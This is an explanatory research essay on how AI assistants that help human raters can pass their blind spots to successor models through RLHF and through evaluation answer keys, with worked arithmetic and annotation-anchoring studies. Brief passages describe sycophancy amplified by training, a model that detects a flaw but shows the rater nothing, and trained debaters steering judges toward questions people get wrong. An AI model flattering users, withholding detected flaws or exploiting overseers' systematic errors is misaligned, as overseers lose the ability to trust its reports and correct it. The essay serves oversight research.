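# Circular dependencies in using human-AI teams to train better human-AI teamwork

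## How can an assistant end up training its own successor through human raters?

Developers train AI models on people's judgments of what the models produce, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of these raters, who may be paid contractors or ordinary users, now work with an AI assistant that points out errors or proposes a verdict. This creates a circular dependency because the assistant influences the ratings used to train the next model, which may become the next assistant. If the assistant misses some kind of error, the rater may miss it too, and training can then reward the successor for making it.

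The dependency can arise wherever raters get AI help. It matters especially for collaborative models, which are trained to work well with a person over several turns, for example by asking, suggesting and correcting. This is because judging whether such a model did its job depends largely on people, and often no automatic check exists.

### From a preference to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the process in three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Raters then see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. In the last step, the language model writes many new answers, most of which raters never see. The reward model scores these answers in the raters' place, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that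 high-scoring answers become more likely.

The standard reward model gives each answer a score *r* and ties the scores to choices with one formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Training sets the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters pick answer A over answer B three times in four, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1.1, and if they split evenly, it is zero. Careless slips go in both directions, so with enough data they shrink the gap between a good answer and a bad one without reversing it. But a blind spot is a kind of error that a judge misses systematically, so collecting more ratings from the same judge does not correct for it.

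Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but low in bias, while preference data from AI models has little noise but a lot of bias. The rule is rough, since Lambert also lists biases that raters commonly share, such as a preference for long answers. It also doesn't cover ratings that humans give with AI help.

Raters also only compare answers, and as Lambert points out, the chosen answer has to be better than the alternative but not necessarily correct. When both answers share a flaw, the comparison doesn't reveal it. Developers repeat the process because preferences are most useful when they concern outputs from the current family of models. Meta's Llama 2, for example, went through 14 stages of data collection.

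### When raters judge a whole interaction

Most RLHF rewards one reply at a time, which suits teamwork poorly. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an engaging article. A model that handles each request well in isolation will draft an introduction and then list some conclusions, but the two may not fit together. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone is less helpful at that moment but leads to a better article. The paper's training method therefore scores a reply by the expected value of the whole conversation that follows. That value combines how well the final result meets the user's goal, how much text the user had to read and write, and how engaging the exchange was.

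An outsider can judge two short answers, but in a longer, live conversation, the person best placed to say whether the model helped is the one it was helping. Lambert records a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes the prompts should also rate the replies. Combining the roles invites sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them, but separating them makes multi-turn data impractical because the conversation has to continue in real time. So the rater often belongs to the team being rated, and by the last turn the draft in front of them is partly the model's work.

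Training for this kind of teamwork is still uncommon. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* (2026), which announced a set of models built for real-time collaboration, argues that AI labs often prioritize autonomous work and that current models and interfaces are poorly suited to keeping people involved.

### Why raters get help

Raters need help because checking has become hard. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the human judge as fast becoming the weak link in oversight, since each generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs. The problem had already appeared in computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's training data reviewed short programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about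 fifty minutes on each example, but still missed many bugs. The researchers also ran an AI critic over ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless" and showed its objections to a second rater, who found a substantial problem in 24% of cases. Without the critic, second raters marked such answers down equally far only 6% of the time.

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call the general remedy amplified oversight, which means using AI to strengthen human supervision of AI. Their standard is that a person's feedback on an output should be as good as if that person understood all the reasons behind the output and had unlimited time to reflect. In their example, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a legal contract of several thousand pages, but a second AI could point to a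 few suspect lines, and a lawyer could quickly decide whether those lines contain a flaw.

The arrangement saves labor by letting the AI choose where the human looks. It works for flaws that the second AI raises. To find a flaw that it does not raise, the lawyer would still have to read several thousand pages, and may be less inclined to do so.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two ways of combining people and AI. In rater assistance, the person sees the AI's critique, evidence or verdict before deciding. In hybridization, the person and the AI judge separately, and a rule then picks or merges their answers. An assisted judgment is a rating or label that a person gives after seeing output from an AI helper, and an unassisted judgment is one given without seeing any AI output about the answer. Of the two methods, only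 hybridization can leave the human judgment unassisted.

### The circle, with an editing assistant

Suppose a company offers an editing assistant that is good at fixing grammar and structure and catching unsupported claims, but never flags a missing counterargument. A user gives it an essay in favor of making the city's buses free. The user hasn't addressed who would pay for the lost fares, and the assistant improves the prose without pointing out the omission.

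The company now trains a successor. A rater compares two recorded editing sessions on that essay. In session A, the candidate model tightens the sentences and improves the transitions. In session B, it polishes less and asks the writer how to answer a reader who wonders about the cost of free buses. The sessions are long, so the rater reviews the resulting drafts with the existing assistant. The assistant lists three clumsy sentences in draft B and none in draft A, and doesn't mention the cost. The rater has a queue to get through and chooses A.

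The reward model receives one more example in which a rater chose the smoother draft over the one with the counterargument. After enough similar choices, it gives lower scores to sessions in which the model interrupts the polishing to ask an awkward question, and the successor learns to ask fewer. The company releases the successor and gives it to the raters as their assistant for the next round.

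The rater and the assistant made the same error on this item by missing the cost question. Nobody in this story prefers one-sided essays, and the rater might well have agreed that cost mattered if anyone had raised it. The chain could have broken if the rater had thought of the fares unprompted, or if the assistant had come from a different developer and lacked this gap.

An assistant can be closely related to the model whose answers it helps raters judge. For example, McAleese and colleagues started their critic and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model, and drew nearly all of the critic's training inputs from OpenAI's own RLHF pipeline. This common origin is a reason to suspect common blind spots, though the study did not measure the overlap. An assistant that reports no flaw may also have detected one. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice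 flaws* (2022) reported that the company's models were better at telling whether an answer was flawed than at writing a critique that explained the flaw. An editing assistant might therefore have some internal signal that the bus essay is weak but show the rater nothing about it.

Raters can contribute to such a system to the extent that they make different mistakes from the AI. People and AI are complementary when together they do better than the better of the two alone. Shi and colleagues measured the potential for this complementarity on 3,957 safety-related items. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet judged 65.3% of them correctly, and committees of three unassisted raters judged 62.5% correctly. The committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, while the model was right and the committees wrong on 15.5%. Always choosing whichever side was right would therefore have given 78.0% accuracy.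 The 12.7% is the share of items on which a developer can get a correct judgment from the raters but not from the model. An assistant that draws raters toward its own answers reduces that share, even if their average accuracy rises because they also copy the answers it gets right.

### Three places where AI influence enters

An assistant's influence on its successor is most visible when raters use the assistant in their work, and a developer can at least record when a rater used it and what it displayed.

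AI can also replace the people. Wu and colleagues train with simulated users, language models that play the human side of a conversation, because sampling many possible continuations with real people would cost too much. A model judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater, supplies the engagement part of their reward. Developers have a financial incentive to make these substitutions, since Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at a dollar or more in 2026 and that of an AI preference at less than a cent. In the bus example, a simulated essay writer that overlooks fares will not object when the editor omits them, and a model judge that also overlooks fares will score the session as a success.

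The last entry point is the habits of people who already use the assistant. Many applications collect users' preferences during everyday work, through a thumbs-up button or a choice between two replies, and Lambert notes that some companies train on them. Someone who has edited with the same assistant for a year may have come to judge essays by how closely they resemble the assistant's. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) makes the underlying point, in a more hopeful context, that people acquire judgment through continuous contact with their work, and they increasingly do that work alongside AI. If such a user rates a draft without seeing any AI output about it, the judgment is unassisted by the definition above, but the assistant may still have shaped it through earlier use, which switching off the rater's AI helper doesn't undo.

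### The same circle in testing

The circular dependency described so far occurs in training, where assisted judgments shape the model. A separate one can occur in testing, where assisted judgments serve as the answer key. Either can occur without the other. The first can make a model worse, while the second can make test results misleading, either by hiding that a model is worse or by making a better model look bad.

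In a hypothetical set of 100 test essays, 30 lack an important counterargument. Labelers prepare the answer key with the editing assistant's help and mark only 6 of the 30. One successor flags no missing counterarguments. Its true accuracy is 70%, but it scores 94% because it disagrees with the key on only 6 essays. Another successor correctly flags all 30, disagrees with the key on 24 essays, and scores 76%. A developer who trusts the key will release the less accurate model.

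The way to avoid this circularity is to use an answer key that does not depend on the assistant. McAleese and colleagues built one by paying contractors to insert bugs into working answers and record what they had inserted. They also tested on bugs that earlier raters had found in real outputs, a more natural set but one that excludes any bug every rater missed. An editor can create a similar test for missing counterarguments by deleting one from a balanced essay. It is much harder to plant a failure of teamwork, such as a question the model should have asked four turns earlier. Jain and colleagues expect reliable reference labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and suspect that some domains, including moral reasoning, may already lack a good way of getting them.

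### An open question

The worry dates to at least 2022, when OpenAI wrote that models might learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors they systematically miss. OpenAI proposed AI assistance as a solution. Around the same time, a contributor to an online forum on AI safety warned that fine-tuning a model on its own outputs could amplify its existing failures, but conceded that experiments had so far found more benefit than harm. The contributor considered AI critiques with a human making the final decision a sensible middle ground, reasoning that the human limits the model's influence over its own training data, but the extent of that limit is now in doubt.

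The circle could entrench errors, as in the bus example. It could also correct them, since an assistant that catches what tired raters overlook gives its successor cleaner data than the raters would have produced alone. It may well do both, removing clumsy sentences and factual errors while leaving missing counterarguments unaddressed. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that their critic might remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. Ideally, they would have trained one model on ratings made with the critic and another on ratings made without it, then compared the two, but they judged this test too expensive.

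## When does a feedback loop preserve a blind spot, and when does it remove one?

We can partly predict the result of the experiment that McAleese and colleagues found too expensive to run by using arithmetic. In the standard reward model, the reward for avoiding an error depends directly on how often raters catch that error.

Take pairs of outputs that differ in one respect only: one contains a certain kind of error and the other doesn't. If raters prefer the correct output with probability *p*, the preference formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, can be turned around to give the gap in reward that training will learn:

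$$r(\text{correct}) - r(\text{flawed}) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap is positive when *p* is above one half, zero at one half and negative below it. The correct output gets an advantage of about 0.41 if raters choose correctly 60% of the time, and the flawed output gets the same advantage if they choose correctly 40% of the time.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the assumption behind this use of the formula. Each output has one true value, and each annotator judges it with a personal bias that varies randomly between annotators. A bias that an assistant gives to every annotator does not vary this way. Nothing in the recorded choices distinguishes it from a real difference in quality, so the reward model learns it as one.

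### A worked example

In this invented example, the correct choice depends on an error the assistant detects, such as a clumsy sentence, in 90% of training pairs. In the other 10%, it depends on an error the assistant misses, such as a missing counterargument. Raters working alone choose correctly in 70% of the first group and 60% of the second. With the assistant, their accuracy rises to 90% in the first group but falls to 40% in the second.

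| | Unassisted rater | Assisted rater | Majority of five assisted raters, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on errors the assistant detects | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy on errors the assistant misses | 60% | 40% | 32% |
| Overall accuracy | 69% | 85% | 92% |
| Reward for avoiding a detected error | +0.85 | +2.20 | +4.75 |
| Reward for avoiding a missed error | +0.41 | −0.41 | −0.77 |

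Overall accuracy rises by 16 points, and a developer who looked only at that figure would adopt the assistant. But the reward for including a counterargument has changed sign. It doesn't help much that such pairs are rare, because the gap depends on how raters choose within those pairs and not on how many there are. (A real reward model has limited data and capacity, and might blur so small a group into the rest.)

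An assistant that merely fails to mention an error would not produce this reversal. If raters stopped looking for missing counterarguments and chose at random, *p* would be one half and the reward gap zero. For *p* to fall below one half, something has to draw raters toward the flawed output. In the bus example, the assistant did this by listing three clumsy sentences in the draft that dealt with the cost. All three criticisms may have been accurate, but they still counted against the better draft because the assistant had no criticisms of the other one.

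### From reward to behavior

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens after a bias in the ratings enters the reward. It studies sycophancy with raters who have no AI help, but the same mathematics applies to any error that an output either has or lacks. In its idealized account, training reweights the outputs that the model could already produce. It multiplies the probability of each output by *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>, where *r* is the reward and β measures how strongly training favors high-reward outputs, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

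Suppose the model leaves out the counterargument in half of its drafts, and the reward depends only on whether a draft includes it. With assisted raters and β = 1, the odds of an omission rise by a factor of 1.5, so the rate goes from 50% to 60%. With β = 5, the rate reaches 88%, so a modest preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Unassisted raters would have reduced the rate to 40% with β = 1 and 12% with β = 5.

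The account also implies that good raters have little effect on an error the model almost always makes, because they rarely see an alternative to reward. If 99% of drafts omit the counterargument, raters who choose correctly 60% of the time lower that share only to 98.5% at β = 1.

When some pairs are harder to judge than others, the sign of the average reward gap depends on the average of ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), not on average accuracy. Suppose raters choose correctly 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, where the flawed draft is exceptionally polished. They are right on 54% of choices overall, yet the average gap is slightly negative. This result holds exactly only if the preference formula fits the raters' choices. When it doesn't fit, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which the bias must exceed a margin that grows with the misfit.

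The same study also tested whether the sign of the gap predicts behavior. For each question, in which the user suggested or pressed a wrong answer, publicly available reward models scored 64 generated responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made agreement more common on those prompts, and less common on the rest, as the number of samples grew. This supports the link from reward to behavior, but not the earlier link from AI assistance to reward.

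They also conjecture that sycophancy might get worse when people rate the replies to their own prompts, as can easily happen with collaborative models, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it.

### Why more raters may not help

A common remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority. *Jury theorems*, an overview of the mathematics of group decisions, explains that results in favor of majorities often rest on two premises, that voters are competent and that they are independent. In the simplest version, competent means right more than half the time. Raters who are right 40% of the time fail that test, and voting then works against them. The chance that at least three of five independent raters choose correctly is

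$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.4)^k(0.6)^{5-k} \approx 0.32$$

A reward model fitted to these majority verdicts would favor answers that omit the counterargument even more strongly, with a gap of −0.77 instead of −0.41. Overall accuracy would still rise to 92%, because the vote removes nearly all mistakes on the other nine tenths of the pairs.

That calculation treats the five raters as independent, which they are not if they have all read the same suggestion. In the extreme case, where all five simply follow the same cue, they are all right on 40% of these pairs and all wrong on the other 60%. The majority is then no worse than a single rater, but the developer has paid five raters for one opinion. Agreement also becomes misleading, because raters who all follow the cue are unanimously wrong on 60% of these pairs, compared with about 8% for independent raters with 40% accuracy. A quality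 check that keeps unanimous labels and discards disputed ones would keep all the errors caused by the cue.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that because raters share working conditions, the bias those conditions cause may be correlated across raters, and standard checks based on agreement will not remove it. An assistant that appears on every rater's screen is also a shared condition, so it may cause the same kind of bias.

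### Measures that expose the problem

Shi and colleagues split human accuracy according to whether the model's own answer is right. One measure is human accuracy on model-wrong items, which they write as *q*<sub>0</sub>. Another is human accuracy on model-right items, *q*<sub>1</sub>. If the model is right on a share *a* of all items, overall human accuracy is

$$a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0$$

If a model is right 90% of the time, a one-point gain in *q*<sub>1</sub> offsets a nine-point loss in *q*<sub>0</sub>, so overall accuracy stays the same. The better the model, the less you can tell from overall accuracy whether people still catch its mistakes.

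Unassisted raters were right and Claude Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items. This share is an example of what the paper calls the opportunity, which equals (1−*a*)*q*<sub>0</sub>. In the invented example, suppose the assistant's own choice is right on every detectable error and wrong on every missed one. Assistance then raises *q*<sub>1</sub> from 70% to 90% but lowers *q*<sub>0</sub> from 60% to 40%, which shrinks the opportunity from 6% of items to 4%. In the paper's real data, too, assisted raters corrected fewer of the model's errors.

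Another measure, excess joint error, is the share of items that person and model both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were unrelated. In the example, unassisted raters and the assistant are both wrong on 4% of items, against an expected 3.1%. With assistance, both are wrong on 6%, against an expected 1.5%. Assistance raises the excess from 0.9 to 4.5 percentage points even though it halves the raters' mistakes.

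These measures require an answer key that doesn't depend on the assistant. They also require the same model for comparison in both conditions, because otherwise a change in *q*<sub>0</sub> might only reflect a change in which items the model gets wrong.

### The case for letting assistants help train their successors

The idea that such a loop can remove errors is older than the language models now used in such loops. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling. A person first trains an agent on tasks simple enough to judge without help. That agent then helps the person judge a second agent on harder tasks, the second agent helps with a third, and so on.

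Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would need far too long to read and assess every draft, so assistants summarize the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it. People can therefore use their own judgments to train the assistants before relying on them.

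The proposal assumes that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. A standard example from computer science is the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. Finding one may take enormous computation, but checking a proposed route is quick. Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, but they expect it to hold if the person also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

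*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a closely related method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to several copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person can use copies of the improved model to answer harder questions. The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. The margin can be small. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from answers better than its own.

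Christiano and colleagues tested this on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. So the recursion can be stable, at least where the task splits neatly. They noted that the experiment did not show whether people can split up real tasks in the same way.

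Today, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the aim in much the same way, as reducing hard problems of judgment to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

To apply this approach to the editing assistant, the developer might train two specialized helpers for the rater rather than provide a general-purpose one. One would list an essay's main claims, and the other would list the people who would object to each claim. Both lists are short enough for a person to check unaided. A rater comparing the two editing sessions would then see the question of lost fares, even though the original assistant never raised it.

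### Do the leftover errors line up?

This works only if the flaws missed at one level are not the same ones missed at the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant misses 30% of some kind of flaw and a person misses 40%. If they miss flaws independently, 12% get past both, and a second assistant that also misses 30% independently would reduce that to 3.6%. If the person misses everything the assistant misses, 30% get past both, and a second assistant with the same blind spot changes nothing. How much different models' errors overlap in practice has to be measured.

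Leike and colleagues left open whether the mistakes of a narrower agent lead to larger mistakes in its successor, or whether training can dampen them, perhaps by using several agents or by training agents to look for errors. If developers could limit how much these mistakes accumulate, an argument like mathematical induction could establish that the whole chain of agents is sound.

In the puzzles used by Christiano and colleagues, errors accumulated slightly with each added layer of difficulty, because each correct answer depended on several correct answers from the layer below. But the set-up had a safeguard that essay raters lack. When the program asked a basic question, such as whether a direct link joined two points, it got the correct answer from the puzzle, not the model. Every chain of reasoning could therefore end in facts the model could not influence. The program that split up the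 questions also had no blind spots.

Splitting a real task into subtasks can go wrong. Leike and colleagues warned that the subtasks must cover everything, since a new agent may develop in an arbitrary direction on any aspect that nobody assesses. They suggested having another agent point out missing subtasks, but an agent that never considers counterarguments is unlikely to notice that the list omits them.

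Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found what may be a case of this. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks, answered each one, and passed those it was unsure of to people. On the questions where the model was least confident, this improved results by 25 percentage points for reading comprehension and 10 points for looking up facts, but not at all on three tests of detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The figures for each task are rough because this subset had only 191 questions across all the tasks.

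Training can also make errors correlated when they were unrelated at the start. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue this about AI agents that carry out safety research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. In the invented example, suppose half of the model's drafts contain a clumsy passage and half lack a counterargument. After training with assisted raters at β = 1, 10% contain a clumsy passage and 60% lack a counterargument. Missing counterarguments, which the assistant fails to catch, have gone from half of all errors to about six in seven.

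A low error rate among raters on ordinary material therefore offers little reassurance. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* draws the same conclusion about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Repeating a question can average out random human errors, but avoiding a systematic error requires asking different questions. Even if people are wrong about only a small fraction of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters might steer toward unusual questions that people mostly get wrong.

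*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed earlier experiments in which simple methods of assisted oversight worked. It found that the human judges knew things the models didn't, which probably contributed to the good results. Such knowledge makes people less likely to share the model's errors, but the advantage shrinks as models improve.

None of this refutes recursion. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a task is useful as long as people judge each part more accurately than the whole, but they leave open how often this holds for the research tasks that concern them. They add that existing methods have no good way to combine judgments whose errors are correlated. In most fields, repeated work eventually exposes such errors. This happens quickly in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less reliably in psychology.

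### What decides the outcome

The loop removes the blind spot for a kind of error if raters working with the assistant still tend to prefer the correct output and the model produces that output often enough for them to choose it. The assistant doesn't have to detect the error. A transport planner rating the bus essay would probably think of the fares unprompted, and would have more time to do so if the assistant had already dealt with the grammar. Complaints from readers of published essays could also alert a developer to the same omission from outside the loop.

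If raters choose at random, or if every candidate draft omits the cost, the ratings contain no information about the omission, and the successor omits the cost about as often as its predecessor did. If the assistant sways raters toward a draft that omits the cost, the successor makes the error more often.

How much influence it takes to reach that last outcome depends on how good the raters were to begin with. Let *u* be their accuracy without help on errors that the assistant misses, and let *s* be the share of their correct choices that the assistant talks them out of. Assuming that it never corrects them on these errors, their assisted accuracy is *u*(1−*s*), which falls below one half when

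$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{2u}$$

Raters who would have been right 90% of the time can lose up to 44% of their correct choices before the reward changes sign. For raters who would have been right 60% of the time, the sign changes once they lose more than one in six of their correct choices.

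## How far do annotators move toward a model's suggestion?

Experiments are needed to determine how many correct choices raters abandon because of an assistant's suggestions. Most of the relevant experiments come from annotation, the work of attaching labels to data. Annotators often start from pre-annotations, labels that a machine proposes for people to accept or correct. Researchers can measure how far these proposals move annotators by having comparable people label the same material without proposals.

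*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how far annotators move toward a model's suggestion, using 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) labeled each quote with themes from a list of 20, such as not wanting to catch the virus. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Other groups of five did the same task after seeing labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 suggested.

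Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. With suggestions, it chose 81–87%, depending on how the interface presented them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. It was highest when the interface had already highlighted the suggested labels.

Workers took 66–79 seconds per quote with suggestions and 54 seconds without them, although the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted workers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unassisted workers. These figures come from the preprint, which reports 410 annotators across all the experiments, while the published version reports 350.

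### Higher scores for an unchanged model

Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels as an answer key for GPT-4 itself. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are also in the key) with recall (the share of the key's labels that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

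Suppose a model gives a label to 20 quotes and unassisted people give it to 10, with 6 quotes in common. Scored against the people's labels, the model has a precision of 30%, a recall of 60%, and an F1 of 0.40. Then people see the model's suggestions and accept 10 more of them. Their labels cover 20 quotes, 16 of them shared with the model, and F1 doubles to 0.80 even though the model hasn't changed.

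GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted key and 0.79 against the assisted one. In a parallel test in which people saw suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models scored 0.62 against each other, so they agreed with each other more than either agreed with unassisted people. Some of that gap is noise, because the crowd workers often disagreed among themselves, but some of it may be the independent judgment that developers pay people for.

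Suggestions can also change a researcher's conclusions. Unassisted annotators found only 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest of the personal motivations. With GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19, and this motivation tied for second most common.

Since neither key was independently correct, we can't tell from the experiment whether the assisted labels were worse. An older study of grammatical labels comes closer to answering that question. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, worked with five MIT students who had months of practice. For each of 360 sentences, one student labeled the grammar from scratch and another corrected that version. A third corrected the output of Turbo, a parser (a program that analyzes sentence structure), and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. The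 students making corrections didn't know whether the labels came from a person or a program.

This produced three answer keys, and the researchers scored both parsers against each. The scores below are the percentage of words for which a parser correctly identified both the word each depends on and the type of relation.

| Answer key made by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
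| A person's labels | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers tie on the human-based key. Each scores about six or seven points higher on the key made from its own output. Each also scores two or three points higher on the key made from the other's output, because the parsers' outputs share features that human labels lack.

The fifth student, who had not worked on the sentence, then ranked the competing labels without knowing their origin. Students in this role preferred the human-based label in 57–64% of disputed cases. This rose to 74–85% when the student correcting a parser had kept a label that only that parser produced. When both parsers had produced the label, the judges were close to evenly split. So the higher scores did come with worse labels, mainly because of errors that only one parser made.

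### Experts move too

Crowd workers may have little reason to resist a suggestion, so it matters whether specialists behave differently. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to analyze interviews about AI policy in India. Two listed topics unaided and came up with a combined 27. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics and ended up with 12, mostly by grouping and deleting the model's topics instead of adding their own.

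All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One of these was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended even though it took up little of the interviews. With only two people in each group, the difference between the lists could simply reflect who was in which group.

The next stage had a better design, because each expert assigned topics to one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and to another without them. Agreement with GPT-4, adjusted for chance, averaged 44% without suggestions and 72% with them, and was higher with suggestions on all four transcripts. Unlike the crowd workers, the experts also got much faster, going from 96 to 225 words per minute, excluding one expert who was interrupted. At first they questioned the model's broad labels, but they grew more comfortable with them as they worked.

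In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) adapted this design for six analysts reading school improvement plans. They added a condition that warned analysts about anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to influence later judgment, and explicitly advised them to be skeptical of the model's suggestions. The analysts agreed with the model 55% of the time unaided, 73% with suggestions, and 71% with suggestions and the warning. Every analyst worked unaided first and with the warning last, so practice may have contributed to the changes.

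Two 2026 projects took precautions against model suggestions influencing their expert annotators, but did not measure that influence. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, the experts saw no model predictions, and in *WhoSaidIt*, annotators saw them only after recording a first judgment.

### Is it a mistake to follow good advice?

The classic experiments on anchoring used irrelevant information. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) objects to using the same term for how people respond to a model's suggestions, which usually contain information. Someone with good reason to think a model is 85% accurate should normally follow it, and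 will then repeat some of its mistakes.

Collins's main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues. They told crowd workers that a model that predicted whether students would pass a class was 85% accurate, and showed them training examples chosen to match that figure. The model they then used was right only about 60% of the time. In the experiment that included an unaided group, people with the model did worse than unaided people when it was wrong, better when it was right, and about the same overall. Collins argues that workers were not biased for believing what the experimenters told them.

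Collins also thinks that people follow good models too little more often than too much. In a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who could override ten of a model's forecasts made them less accurate on average.

The objection is a good defense of the annotator, but it doesn't remove the problem for training. Take a yes-or-no question on which an annotator is right 60% of the time and an assistant 85% of the time, and assume that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the probability that the assistant is right is

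$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.40}{0.85 \times 0.40 + 0.15 \times 0.60} \approx 0.79$$

If an annotator can't tell which cases the assistant gets wrong, the sensible policy is to accept every suggestion, which gives the developer an exact copy of the assistant's labels. The annotator's overall accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, but accuracy on the items the assistant gets wrong falls from 60% to zero. Losing one in six of the correct choices on those items would be enough to reverse the reward.

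To test whether people follow advice more than they should, researchers need items with known right answers, suggestions that are deliberately wrong on some of them, and an unassisted group to show which errors people would have avoided alone. They also need to tell participants accurately how reliable the suggestions are. They can then compare what people gain from good suggestions with what they lose to bad ones. Schroeder and colleagues and Choi and colleagues had unassisted labels but no independent right answers. Their results show that annotators moved toward the suggestions, but not whether they deferred to the model or were persuaded by a better reading.

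Some texts have no clear right answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that different language models labeled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models labeled differently. When models disagree about a text, a suggestion may determine a label on which experts would have remained split, and nobody can score the result as an error.

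### Checking an answer that is already there

Survey researchers ran into this problem before language models existed. In dependent verification, a checker reviews a first coder's work with the coder's answers in view. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that people who checked lists of housing units added only 81% of the missing ones, and that people who checked coded answers missed at least half of the errors. Independent verification, in which the checker never sees the original answer, finds more of the errors, but it costs more, is harder to organize and introduces errors of its own.

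*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) drew on this research for an experiment with 2,784 crowd workers. Participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether a value presented as AI-extracted was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. Experts had already established the right values. Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

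Participants caught 82% of errors where the suggested number was garbled, such as by confusing two digits, and about 77% where it was a real number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that were impossible to spot without understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

Beck and colleagues had no unassisted group, so the 31% may not reflect deference to the AI. People might have made the same mistakes alone. The results for one table suggest that difficulty explains much of the 31%. The AI's suggestion for that table was correct, but recognizing this required knowing a fine point of the rules, and only 21% of participants accepted it. People who were simply deferring would have accepted it too.

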